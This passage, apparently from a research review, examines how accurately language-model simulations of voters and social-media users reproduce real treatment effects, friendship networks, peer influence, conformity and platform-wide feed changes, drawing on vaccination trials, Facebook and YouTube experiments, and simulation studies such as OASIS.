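For turnout near 50%, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so a median error of 0.054 standard deviations would be about 2.7 points. A forecaster with that accuracy could predict that the letter about neighbours would have a large effect, but could not distinguish the effect of the Facebook message from zero. The conversion is rough, since errors may be smaller for interventions with small effects, and part of each error is noise in the study itself. The mean squared error of 0.0218 implies a root-mean-square error of 0.15 standard deviations, nearly three times the median error, so some forecasts missed badly.

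The studies' different methods may partly explain their different results. Vivalt asked the models for the treatment effect, whereas Batistoni and colleagues asked for one participant's behaviour at a time and calculated the effect by comparing groups. A model that forecasts an effect directly can draw on the knowledge that most interventions change behaviour only slightly. A model that simulates participants makes separate predictions for those in the control and treatment groups, and an error of tens of points in either prediction can easily obscure the small difference between them.

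A campaign that wants only an estimate of an intervention's effect may therefore do better to ask a language model for it directly. But a direct forecast doesn't produce simulated voters who can post, follow each other or see a friend's name in a message. A simulation such as LLM-SocioPol needs such voters, so it depends on the kind of prediction that failed in the vaccination trials.

### Predicting answers and predicting actions

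How well a model predicts also depends on the kind of outcome. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) argues that predicting the number of ballots for a candidate, which anyone can count, is a very different task from estimating the share of likely voters who would choose that candidate today, which is much harder to determine. A language model's training text contains a great deal of what people say about their opinions, but much less that connects those opinions to what the same people did.

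Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared attitudes and actions within the same experiment. The experiment tested 11 climate messages on 59,508 people in 62 countries and measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy and environmental action. They used three small language models to simulate each person's responses from a profile, and fitted two ordinary regressions to the human data for comparison.

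The models predicted individual answers nearly as accurately as the regressions did, with average errors of 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23 to 24. Their errors in predicting treatment effects were about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Both were least accurate at predicting action. When Li and Ji rewrote a message to argue the opposite case, the models' predicted effects on attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted effects on action followed no consistent pattern.

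One reason is that the models overstated the correlation between belief and action. It was 0.11 among the real participants, but in the simulated data it was 0.39 with a plain prompt and 0.75 with a prompt that walked the model through a theory of how values lead to action. Yet the second prompt gave the smallest errors on treatment effects, so the overstated correlation cannot fully explain the errors. Telling the models that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes reduced the error for one message, did almost nothing for another and made a third much worse.

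Tuning a simulated electorate to match past turnout may make it worse at predicting the effect of a mobilization message. Li and Ji chose between prompts by checking how well they reproduced the answers of people who had received no message, which are the only answers a researcher has before an experiment. The best prompt on that test gave the model examples of how similar people had answered, but it increased the error on treatment effects in eight of nine cases. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error for action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

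LLM-SocioPol builds a similar link into its election-day question. It also uses political stances that a model assigned from demographic facts, and these could have a related bias. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Batistoni and colleagues saw the same tendency in predictions of behaviour. Three of their four untuned open models predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income and education, a pattern largely absent among the real participants. A simulated electorate with this bias would have too many certain voters and certain nonvoters, and too few people whose decision a reminder could change.

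### From vaccination to voting

Although there are only two vaccination trials, they are a better guide to simulated turnout than the 70 survey experiments, because voting is more like getting vaccinated than answering a survey. Voting and getting vaccinated both usually take a trip and some time, and both have a deadline, so people who intend to do them sometimes don't. Officials also record who does each, so participants can't inflate the result by giving the answer that sounds responsible.

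The comparison with voting is limited because the largest effects in both trials came from cash, and US law forbids paying people to vote in federal elections. Vaccination also protects the person who gets it, whereas a single vote almost never decides an election, so the motives a message can appeal to differ. The effect of a banner or an online reminder is probably closer to the small effects of the Swedish nudges than to the effect of the payment.

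Elections also repeat, so a simulator of turnout could use past voting to predict who votes, whereas the vaccination trials had no such record. In Sweden, answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccination served a similar purpose. Pilot-trained models that had these answers predicted individual decisions with 15% to 17% less squared error than a forecast that gave everyone in a group the same probability, but they missed most of the payment effect. A treatment effect of 5 percentage points changes the score for individual predictions by only about 0.002, so a simulator could predict who votes almost perfectly and still fail to predict the effect of a message.

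## Whether simulated people influence each other as real people do

In the survey experiments and vaccination trials, each simulated participant answered alone. A simulated network must also predict how someone who has decided to vote affects the people around them, so it needs realistic friendships, posts and reactions to what friends do.

### Why friends vote alike

Friends tend to either both vote or both stay home, for three reasons. One friend may have influenced the other. They may have become friends because they were already alike (homophily). Or something in their shared surroundings, such as a close mayoral race in their town, may bring both to the polls. Only influence produces spillover, in which a message to one friend also affects whether the other votes. If Ana and Ben both vote because of the mayoral race, a message to Ana doesn't change whether Ben votes.

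Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, measured how easily researchers can mistake the other two for influence. Facebook normally showed users a News Feed story when a friend shared a web page. It withheld the story for a small random selection of users and pages, and the resulting drop in sharing gave the true influence. Eckles and Bakshy then replaced this random control group with ordinary users who had not seen a friend's share, as a researcher without an experiment would have to. The resulting estimate was 320% too high, more than four times the true influence. Correcting for common variables such as demographics barely reduced the error, while correcting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of it.

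Similarity between friends inflated the estimate of their influence on link sharing on Facebook. Voting differs from sharing links, but a simulator tuned to match how alike friends are could overestimate influence for the same reason. Fowler tuned the 5% copying rate in the older turnout model this way. If similarity inflated that rate as much as it inflated the Facebook estimate, the correct rate would be nearer 1%.

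Inside a simulation, researchers can avoid the mistake by running the same society with and without the message. They still need friends to resemble each other as much as real friends do, because that similarity determines whom the influence reaches. Suppose half the population are waverers, and only waverers respond to a message or to a friend. If everyone has ten friends chosen at random, a newly persuaded waverer has, on average, five friends she might persuade. If waverers mostly befriend each other, she might have eight, and the same strength of influence produces 60% more spillover.

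Where people live matters in a similar way. LLM-SocioPol does not record where its simulated people live, so its waverers cannot cluster in towns where the race is close or no campaign has called. By the arithmetic above, this omission lowers simulated spillovers.

### Who is friends with whom

Language models can also generate the friendships. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) described 50 invented Americans by gender, age, race, religion and party, and had a model choose friends for one person at a time. The networks resembled eight real friendship networks in the number of ties, how well connected people were, and how often two of a person's friends also knew each other (clustering).

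The simulated networks were far too divided by party. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, friendships between Democrats and Republicans were 82% rarer than chance when the model was given only people's traits, and 66% rarer when it was also given the friendships formed so far. The figure for real Twitter users was 47%. Two of the other models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, produced no cross-party friendships.

The isolation index, which allows a comparison with offline life, is the average share of conservatives among conservatives' contacts minus their average share among liberals' contacts. For example, shares of 70% and 30% give an index of 0.4.

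| Network | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Family | 0.24 |
| People one trusts | 0.30 |
| People one discusses politics with | 0.39 |
| Twitter | 0.40 |
| Generated, model sees existing friendships | 0.53 |
| Generated, model sees only traits | 0.73 |

The Twitter figure may itself be too high, because everyone in the sample followed politicians. But sorting by race and religion seemed too weak in the generated networks.

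*When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (Kilaru, Manikyala et al., 2026) repeated the exercise with the GPT-4.1 models that LLM-SocioPol uses. Party was again the main basis for friendship under three of four prompting methods. When the model generated the whole network at once, the main basis was usually age. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini differed on 9% to 10% of possible ties, while GPT-4.1-Nano differed from each of them on 19% to 24%. Shirani and Bayati used Nano to revise their network, so a larger model would probably have given them a substantially different one.

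The generated networks were also too tightly knit, with a clustering score of 0.61 compared with 0.45 in real ones. This usually reduces spillovers, because a persuaded user's friends mostly influence each other and the effect reaches fewer new people. It can increase spillovers if people vote only after several friends have encouraged them.

LLM-SocioPol probably sorts friends too little by party. Shirani and Bayati placed people in the network at random, and Nano revised their ties before anyone had a political stance, so party could affect friendships only through traits such as education and occupation. Since demographics explained so little of the similarity between friends on Facebook, connected users in LLM-SocioPol are probably not alike enough in their voting habits, which again pushes spillovers down. In a simulator that shows the model each person's party, the excess sorting would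 probably push spillovers up if people respond more to their own side.

Simulated networks need to be checked on more than their overall level of partisan sorting. Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, had five language models choose friendships among 100 respondents to a national election survey. The respondents had reported how many of their friends and family were Democrats or Republicans. Only a third of the 1,000 resulting networks resembled real friendship networks on all five structural measures. Depending on the prompt, that share ranged from 2% when the model considered one candidate at a time to 80% when it chose from lists of 50.

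Three of the models separated the parties more than respondents reported, and the worst of them had errors above one point on a five-point scale. The other two gave people, including Republicans, too few Republican contacts. Some of this error may come from the scoring, which treats an answer of "none" the same as any share up to 20%.

Two networks with almost the same overall sorting could surround the same person with different people. This is more worrying for mobilization, because spillover depends on who surrounds the people a message can move. For one model, Qwen2.5 7B, the difference was around a full point for several combinations of parties, even among networks that passed every structural test. The models also gave nonvoters, the people a turnout campaign most needs to reach, too few Republican contacts. This error could raise or lower spillovers, depending on whether the missing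 contacts were likely voters.

### What simulated users write to each other

Once simulated people are connected, they can influence each other only through text. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested how closely a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, could imitate real people on X. They collected posts by American and German legislators from the first half of 2023, along with ordinary users' replies. In one version they put examples in the model's prompt, and in the other they fine-tuned the model on such examples.

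They scored the imitations with BLEU, which measures the overlap in words and short phrases between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.019 to 0.239 for English replies, but only from 0.005 to 0.021 for German ones. The researchers suggest that the English results are better because the original training of language models includes more English text.

A low BLEU score does not by itself show that an imitation is poor, because people can make the same point in different words. Tone is more relevant to persuasion, and the English results for tone are mediocre. The correlation between the sentiment of real and imitated replies was 0.39 with prompting and 0.59 after fine-tuning. LLM-SocioPol relies on prompting and gives its simulated users no real posts to imitate. It is unknown whether this raises or lowers spillovers. Unconvincing posts would influence people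 less, but the simulated readers are also language models and may not react as people would.

Münker and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 97% of the time in English and 70% in German. However, half the posts in the test had received a reply, whereas real users ignore most of what they see. If a user replied to 1% of 10,000 posts, the English classifier would correctly predict about 97 of the 100 real replies, but it would also predict about 280 that never happened. A simulator built on it would contain nearly four times too many replies, which would increase spillovers. LLM-SocioPol avoids this by telling its simulated users to reply sparingly, but this means its designers decide how much contact there is.

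The study covers only the most active users and single exchanges. Composta, Fontana and colleagues, in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, followed whole conversations instead. They gave 100 agents the political leanings and activity levels of Italian Twitter users from the 2022 election and let them post, reply and follow each other for 21 simulated days.

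The researchers compared the share of replies that each of four political coalitions directed at itself and at the others. For replies within a coalition, the median correlation with the real data reached 0.85 in the best setting. But with only four coalitions, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, and about 91% of the runs did not reach that threshold. For replies between coalitions, median correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.4.

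The agents also updated their opinions at the end of each day. Composta and colleagues compared these changes with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula for social influence:

$$x_i(t+1)=s_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t)+(1-s_i)\,x_i(0)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion on day $t$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight they give to contact $j$, and $s_i$ is their openness to influence. If someone starts at 2 on LLM-SocioPol's voting scale, has an openness of 0.2, and has friends who average 3, the formula gives a new opinion of $0.2\times3+0.8\times2=2.2$.

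Opinions drifted towards neutral in both the formula and the agents, but the formula produced gradual change, while the agents moved in sudden jumps or not at all. On civil rights, one coalition of agents shifted to full approval and the other three did not move. This comparison cannot show which is more accurate, because the formula is not a record of what real Italians thought. But if real influence is gradual, agents that move in steps will miss most of it. In LLM-SocioPol, a person whose friends move them from 2 to 2.2 still has to answer 2, so the friends' influence is lost and the measured spillovers are too low.

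Composta's agents almost never unfollowed anyone, whereas real users unfollow people who annoy them. This difference increases the simulated spillovers, though probably only slightly over three weeks.

### Conforming to a majority

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s measured conformity directly. Participants judged the length of a line after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapts the experiment for 12 language models. Each model answered questions about line lengths, science and logic after seeing seven other participants agree on a wrong answer. Some versions labeled those participants as members of the model's own group or of another group.

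| Who gives the wrong answer | People | Models answering directly | Models reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without a label | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

*Share adopting the group's wrong answer. The human figures come from a 1990 study by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, as Soffer and colleagues report it.*

The models followed an unlabelled majority less than half as often as people did, and their own group less than a third as often. That would make spillovers smaller in a simulation than among real people. But the comparison may not apply to voting, because a model can often work out the right answer to a science question, while there is no right answer to how likely User 16 is to vote. Earlier studies that Soffer and colleagues review found that models conformed more when they were uncertain, so simulated voters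 may conform more than the models did here.

Conformity also varies widely between models. Llama-3.2-3B conformed 40.8% of the time, while none of the other eleven exceeded 16.9%. The earlier studies suggest that larger models generally conform less. In LLM-SocioPol, less-educated users may therefore follow their friends more readily simply because smaller models simulate them.

People and models also differ when the majority is not unanimous. In Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally from the majority's own group did not change the models' conformity. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally belonged to the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. Most real voters know some people who vote and some who don't. If one abstaining friend makes it easier for a real person to stay at home but not for a simulated user,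 simulated spillovers will be too high wherever most friends vote.

More conformity would not necessarily correct LLM-SocioPol's weak spillover. The message names the recipient's friends who plan to vote, so much of the recipient's response to those names counts as part of the message's direct effect. A more conformist model could raise the direct effect, which is already too large, by more than it raises the spillover.

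Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, confirm that the most capable models conform as well. They ask a model the same question many times and compare the spread of its answers before and after showing it an invented consensus. Researchers could use the same method on a simulated voter, asking a hundred times how likely User 16 is to vote with no friends named, then a hundred times with one friend named, and so on up to six. Averaging each set of answers would reveal changes too small to appear in a single whole-number answer.

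### Discussion in groups

Zhu and colleagues come closer to testing persuasion by argument, as distinct from following a majority, because their simulated participants discussed foreign-policy problems before deciding. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate every member of the groups they recreated, which were 406 human groups of equals and 365 groups in which a leader decided after hearing advisers.

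Across three experiments and two kinds of group, the treatment moved human and simulated groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons. In four of the six, they also agreed on whether there was a statistically significant effect and which way it went. This is limited evidence about influence, because every member of a group read the same version of the problem, so the treatment could change the group's decision even if members ignored each other. In the original human experiments, discussion had not significantly reduced the biases people showed when deciding alone. A simulation without discussion might therefore have matched the human groups about as well.

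The amount of disagreement after the discussion is better evidence of what happened inside the groups. On two of the three problems, the simulated members' answers ended up closer together than the human members' did. This would happen if simulated members influenced each other too strongly, which would also increase spillovers. But a single model played every member, so they may have agreed before the discussion began. Sharing a model is an extreme case of sharing surroundings, with no human counterpart. Comparing each member's answers before and after the discussion would separate the two explanations.

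A network simulation also has to predict correctly which people respond to a message, because they are the ones who pass it on. Zhu and colleagues tested 108 combinations of treatment and personal trait among participants who decided alone, to see whether the trait changed the treatment's effect. The human and simulated results agreed on 91 combinations, and in all 91 the trait made no detectable difference. The simulation reproduced none of the six differences found among the humans and produced eleven that were not found among them. A simulation that predicts the wrong responders can overestimate or underestimate spillover, depending on whether those people have more or fewer persuadable friends than the actual responders.

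### Households and other offline ties

The close friends who accounted for the Facebook spillover also meet face to face. Leaving those meetings out of a simulation lowers its estimate of spillovers, probably by more than any other omission does.

To add households, modellers would first need to know who lives with whom. The census records in LLM-SocioPol can show that a man is a husband but not who his wife is. Modellers would need data on whole households, or a rule for pairing records so that spouses resemble each other in age, education and voting habits as much as real spouses do. They would also have to add people who never use the platform, since a user who sees a message may bring a spouse who isn't on the platform to the polls.

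The program would then need a way for housemates to affect each other, because the election-day prompt mentions nobody else. Many voters in the Danish survey had gone to the polling station together. The program could imitate this by asking one housemate first and then telling the other what the first one did.

In the Danish and American household studies, 30% to 60% of the direct effect passed between voters who lived together. If every user in LLM-SocioPol lived with one other voter and the same share passed between them, households would add 1.2 to 2.3 points of spillover to the existing 1.7. The ratio of spillover to direct effect would rise from 0.4 to between 0.7 and 1.0, which is still below both Facebook estimates but within the sampling error of the 2010 estimate.

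Friends and colleagues outside the home would be harder to add to the simulation. Copying the online network would not work, because families and trusted friends are less divided by party than Twitter users are. Asking a language model to invent these ties would make the division worse, judging by the networks that Chang and colleagues generated.

Researchers could let the language model determine how strongly housemates respond to each other, rather than building the 30% or 60% into the program, and test the result against the household experiments. They could create a few thousand simulated couples, show the message to one partner in each, and measure how much of the effect reaches the other. This would need no feed, follow links or platform, so a failure would indicate a problem with how the agents influence each other.

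## Simulating changes to a whole platform

A platform can give a new feed to 1% of its users and compare them with the rest, but those users still read posts by people on the old feed, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if everyone switched. A simulation can give everyone the new feed, which is the best argument for using one.

### Why changing some users' feeds is not enough

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) uses a power grid to illustrate the problem. Suppose engineers want to know whether surges in demand cause blackouts, so they raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If they raise demand at many substations, the whole grid loses power, including the control group. In both cases the treated and control substations have the same outcome,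 so the engineers wrongly conclude that surges are harmless.

On social media, the links between users create feedback. Suppose a new feed makes each user share 4 fewer political posts a month, and users also cut their own sharing by half of any drop in their friends' sharing. In an experiment on 1% of users, the treated group shares about 4 fewer posts than the rest. If everyone gets the new feed, each user shares 4 fewer posts at first, then 2 fewer because friends share less, then 1 fewer because of that drop, and so on. With a direct effect $d$ and a feedback rate $c$ below 1, the total effect is

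$$d+cd+c^2d+\dots=\frac{d}{1-c}$$

The total is 5 posts when $c$ is 0.2, 8 when it is 0.5, and 20 when it is 0.8. The small experiment gives about 4 in all three cases. A simulation improves on the experiment only if its users respond to each other about as strongly as real people do.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that a few weeks without Facebook cannot reveal what years of using it did to people's opinions or to their choice of whom to follow. Similarly, if someone can still speak a language after a week without the language app Duolingo, that doesn't mean the app taught them nothing.

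They conclude that experiments on individuals cannot identify effects on a whole society, and they want researchers to combine such experiments with observational data and models. This is too sweeping for outcomes with little feedback, where a small experiment measures nearly the whole effect. But they give a good example of what a model can add. Experiments had suggested that crowd-sourced fact-checks greatly reduce the sharing of false posts. A model of how misinformation spread during the 2020 US election predicted that the fact-checks would hardly reduce exposure, because posts from influential accounts spread before a fact-check appears. Later observational studies confirmed that the fact-checks came too late. However, that model treated misinformation as a contagion, with rates taken from data, and did not use language models to simulate users.

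### The 2020 election experiments

Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply their argument to the experiments that Meta and a group of academics ran around the 2020 US election. In one of them, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting users a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, and saw more political and untrustworthy content on both and less uncivil content on Facebook. Of two other experiments, one removed reshared posts from feeds and the other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. According to Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023), neither change had much effect on political attitudes.

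The standard algorithm still affected users with chronological feeds, because it influenced what their friends saw and passed on. It may also influence what people write. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this possibility about a similar comparison on Twitter: if users have learned to write the kind of post that the algorithm promotes, those posts also fill the chronological feed.

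The experiment most relevant to mobilization is *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. They then counted how many of six political activities each person reported, such as donating, attending a protest or posting about politics. Staying off Facebook lowered this measure of participation by 0.167 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram lowered it by 0.090. Most of the drop came from online activities, such as posting about politics and signing petitions.

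Turnout barely changed, whether the researchers used people's own reports or official records. They could rule out effects larger than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. That limit is four times the effect of the 2010 Facebook message, so access to Facebook could still have changed turnout by more than the message did.

The people who left also had friends still on Facebook, who could tell them about the election in person. Allcott and colleagues warn that removing many users, or the whole platform, could change how people get information and what the media cover. Closing Facebook could therefore have a larger or smaller effect than one person leaving.

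### A comparison feed that changed during the study

The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. During that time, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's standard feed to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these changes altered the control group's feed.

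Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the standard feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data on news views, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share fell by about 24% in the months after the election. They argue that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the reported difference.

If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the standard feed was 59. Had the emergency changes lowered the standard feed's share by 24% throughout the study, it would have been roughly 78 without them, or 22% below the chronological feed. But the drop covered only 51 of the study's 91 days, so the difference without the changes would have been about 32%. The standard feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The two teams defined "untrustworthy"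 differently, though, and a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect of the changes.

The original researchers replied that their conclusions stand, because they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Meta said it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the measures but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

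The dispute also makes the experiment harder to use as a benchmark. A simulator would have to reproduce both feeds, and the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public. The changes were a rare case of a feed changing for everyone, but there was no unchanged Facebook to compare with. The 24% drop is therefore only a before-and-after difference, and other events after the election may have contributed to it.

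### Adding news to simulated feeds

Researchers have compared a simulation with a field experiment for one kind of feed change. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* tested ways to increase engagement with news on OASIS, a framework for simulating social networks of up to a million language-model agents. OASIS shows each agent a feed, carries out the actions the model chooses and stores them in the agent's memory.

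The researchers generated 15,000 agents, gave each a name, age, gender and education, and had GPT-4o-mini play them. They analysed the 13,835 that took at least one action during the 20 steps of the simulation. At each step, an agent read 40 real Twitter/X posts and could like, comment on or repost them, or follow the accounts that posted them. Four treatments added posts from 35 reputable news outlets.

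| Change to the feed | News actions per step | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts in random positions | 0.23 | 7.6% |
| The same two, with a celebrity shown as the author | 0.35 | 15.0% |
| Four news posts in random positions | 0.36 | 12.0% |
| Two news posts in first and third place | 1.62 | 40.8% |

Position mattered most in this simulation, but the results do not show what would happen if a platform moved news to the top for everyone. OASIS can simulate interaction between users, but the researchers did not let agents write posts, and they drew every feed at random from a fixed collection. One agent's reposts and follows therefore had no effect on which posts another agent saw. The feedback rate $c$ is close to zero by design, so the simulation estimates the same kind of effect as an experiment on separate individuals.

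### The comparison with YouTube

The field experiment, by Yu and colleagues (2024), nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. To compare the two studies on the same scale, the researchers divided the increase in the share of news in what people watched, or agents acted on, by the increase in the share of news in what they were shown.

| | More news shown (pp) | More news chosen (pp) | Ratio |
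|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube users | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two added posts | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
| Agents, four added posts | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

The ratios are similar, but even a program that liked posts at random could produce a similar ratio. It would give news the same share of its likes as news had in the feed, so its ratio would be exactly 1. The result for four added posts is closer to 1 than to the YouTube users' ratio. The agents' responses to the top post in the feed also suggest that they paid little attention to whether a post was news. In that position, news posts received an average of 0.94 actions and ordinary posts 0.99.

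The match also depends on how one measures the increase in news shown on YouTube. Yu and colleagues reported about 8.73 percentage points. The simulation study uses 11.99, recalculated from the public data to cover the same period and use the same kind of average as the viewing figures. This is reasonable, but the original figure would give a ratio of 1.87, and the simulated ratios would be 29% and 41% too low.

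Watching a video also differs from liking a post. On YouTube, people who watch more news get more news recommended to them, so their own choices partly caused the increase in news they were shown. But the simulated feeds did not respond to what the agents did.

The comparison covers only the treatments that added news in random positions. The researchers know of no comparable human experiment on the celebrity names or on moving news to the top. The order of text in the prompt could explain the whole effect of moving news to the top, even if the agents had no interest in news. With no news added, the first three of the 40 posts received 70% of all actions. If those actions were split evenly among the three positions, news in two of them would receive about 47% of all actions, which is more than the 41% it received.

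People scroll and scan a feed, but the model receives all 40 posts as one long text. The researchers recommend separating a post's rank from its place in the prompt. One way would be to label each post with its rank and list the posts in random order.

### Six reforms on a simulated platform

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) comes closer to simulating changes to a whole platform, because its agents write posts, repost them and choose whom to follow. The simulation had 500 agents, with profiles based on a national election survey, and ran for 10,000 steps. Each feed contained five posts from accounts the agent followed and five popular posts from accounts it did not.

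In an initial check, the platform reproduced three patterns known from real social media, though the third only weakly. About 92% of follow links joined users of the same political group, and the top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. More partisan users also tended to have more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11, so partisanship explained about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

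Larooij and Törnberg then tested six reforms, each applied to every user:

- Showing strangers' posts in order of time, not popularity, spread attention much more evenly but increased the advantage of partisan users.
- Giving less prominence to popular posts also spread attention, though less.
- Showing more posts from the other party changed almost nothing.
- Favouring posts that scored high on empathy and reasoning cut same-group links to about 87% and reduced the partisan advantage, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.
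- Hiding follower and repost counts had little effect on the network.
- Hiding users' biographies had little effect either.

They suggest that the problems of social media may come from its basic structure and not from its algorithms. Their results are evidence against this for unequal attention, because removing the popularity ranking lowered the Gini coefficient for followers, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, from 0.83 to 0.51. Their explanation fits political sorting better, since the chronological feed did not reduce it. But Chang and colleagues found that language models sort friends by party more than real people do, so some of the sorting may come from the model. Hiding the biographies made little difference, which suggests that they were not the main cause.

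Larooij and Törnberg made each reform more extreme than a real platform would, so they treat its effect as an upper limit. This holds only if real users respond no more strongly than the agents do. If the agents are more loyal to their party than real users are, a reform that fails in the simulation could still work on a real platform.

Reproducing familiar patterns is also weak evidence that a simulation can predict how a platform would respond to change. A network may be divided because users seek out their own side or because the feed rarely shows them anyone else. Showing more posts from the other party would do little in the first case but a lot in the second.

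The Meta experiment on chronological feeds offers a more direct test for one of the six reforms. Its clearest result was that users spent much less time on the platform. The simulation could not reproduce this because it keeps choosing agents at random to act until the last step, so no agent can lose interest and leave. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that their model omits the user's experience and call their findings a starting point for further research.

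The simulation also leaves out a platform's history. The most popular user ended with an average of 203 followers on the unreformed platform and 56 with chronological ordering. Agents could not unfollow anyone, so chronological ordering must have been in place while the network was growing. A real platform would introduce it after its biggest accounts had gained their followers.

### Experiments on open platforms

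Testing these simulations better requires more experiments on real feeds. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) points out that such experiments usually need the platform's cooperation, which is rare. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using platforms such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build their own feeds, apps and moderation tools for real users.

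Researchers could, for example, build two Bluesky feeds with the same news posts, one that puts the news at the top and one that puts it in random positions. They could randomly assign volunteers to the feeds and compare how often they liked or reposted the news. This would provide the missing human benchmark for the largest effect in the OASIS study. The researchers could publish the code for both feeds so that a simulator could use the same ones. Unlike outsiders studying Facebook in 2020, they would know about any change to either feed, although other parts of Bluesky could still change during the experiment.

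These experiments rely on volunteers, so they are limited in size and may attract unusual users. Condom-Tibau and colleagues also note that a modified feed exists alongside the default one. Most of a volunteer's friends would stay on the default feed, so the experiment would still not measure the effect of changing the feed for everyone.

Recruiting whole groups of connected users, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend, would come closer to testing a platform-wide change. Researchers could give the new feed to everyone in some groups and to no one in others. In the earlier example, giving the feed to separate individuals reduced sharing by 4 posts a month. If giving it to whole groups reduced sharing by 6, the extra 2 would be evidence that users in a group affect each other's sharing. A simulator that predicted a drop of 4 in both experiments would match the result for separate individuals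 but fail to reproduce this influence.

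## Which counterfactual questions a simulation can answer

A counterfactual question asks how an outcome would differ if one thing had been different, such as how many more people would have voted if everyone had received a reminder. A simulation answers it by subtracting one run from another. The simulated difference equals the real one if four conditions hold:

1. The change to the prompt alters the treatment and nothing else.
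2. The agents respond to the treatment as the target population would.
3. The rules by which agents influence each other still hold under the new condition.
4. Nothing missing from the simulation would change the effect.

A simulation that breaks these conditions can still be right by luck, if its errors cancel. Some omissions are also harmless, such as leaving out the weather if rain lowers turnout by the same amount in both runs. But if a fifth of the real population missed the registration deadline and could not vote, a simulation with no deadline would overstate the effect, giving 1 percentage point instead of 0.8.

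### What changes when the prompt changes

The first condition is easy to meet in older models with hand-written rules, because each agent is a list of stored values and the modeller can change one without changing the others. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* argues that such models may avoid the problem of never seeing the same person both with and without a treatment, because the same agents go through both runs. A language-model agent, by contrast, has only a few stored facts, and the model fills in the rest with each prompt. If the treatment affects what the model fills in, the agent is no longer the same person in both runs.

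In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o-mini play a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal price. When they raised today's price and asked the model to fill in missing details, it gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for the competing product, and a later expiry date. Those details do go together in real shops, but an experimenter who changes today's price cannot change what the customer paid last month.

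The simulated purchases were also implausible. In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, people became less willing to buy as the price rose. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, willingness to buy first rose with the price and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. The model may have associated low prices with milk that was about to go off, although the experiment does not prove this.

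The same thing can happen with a message about voting. Suppose a prompt describes a 34-year-old nurse without mentioning whether she usually votes. Half the people who fit the description are regular voters with an 80% chance of voting, and half are occasional voters with a 30% chance. The treated prompt adds that six of her friends plan to vote, which would actually raise anyone's chance by one percentage point. But people whose friends vote are often voters too, so the model treats her as a regular voter 60% of the time instead of 50%.

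| | Share treated as regular voters | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 50% | 55% |
| Message, same people | 50% | 56% |
| Message, as the model fills in the details | 60% | 61% |

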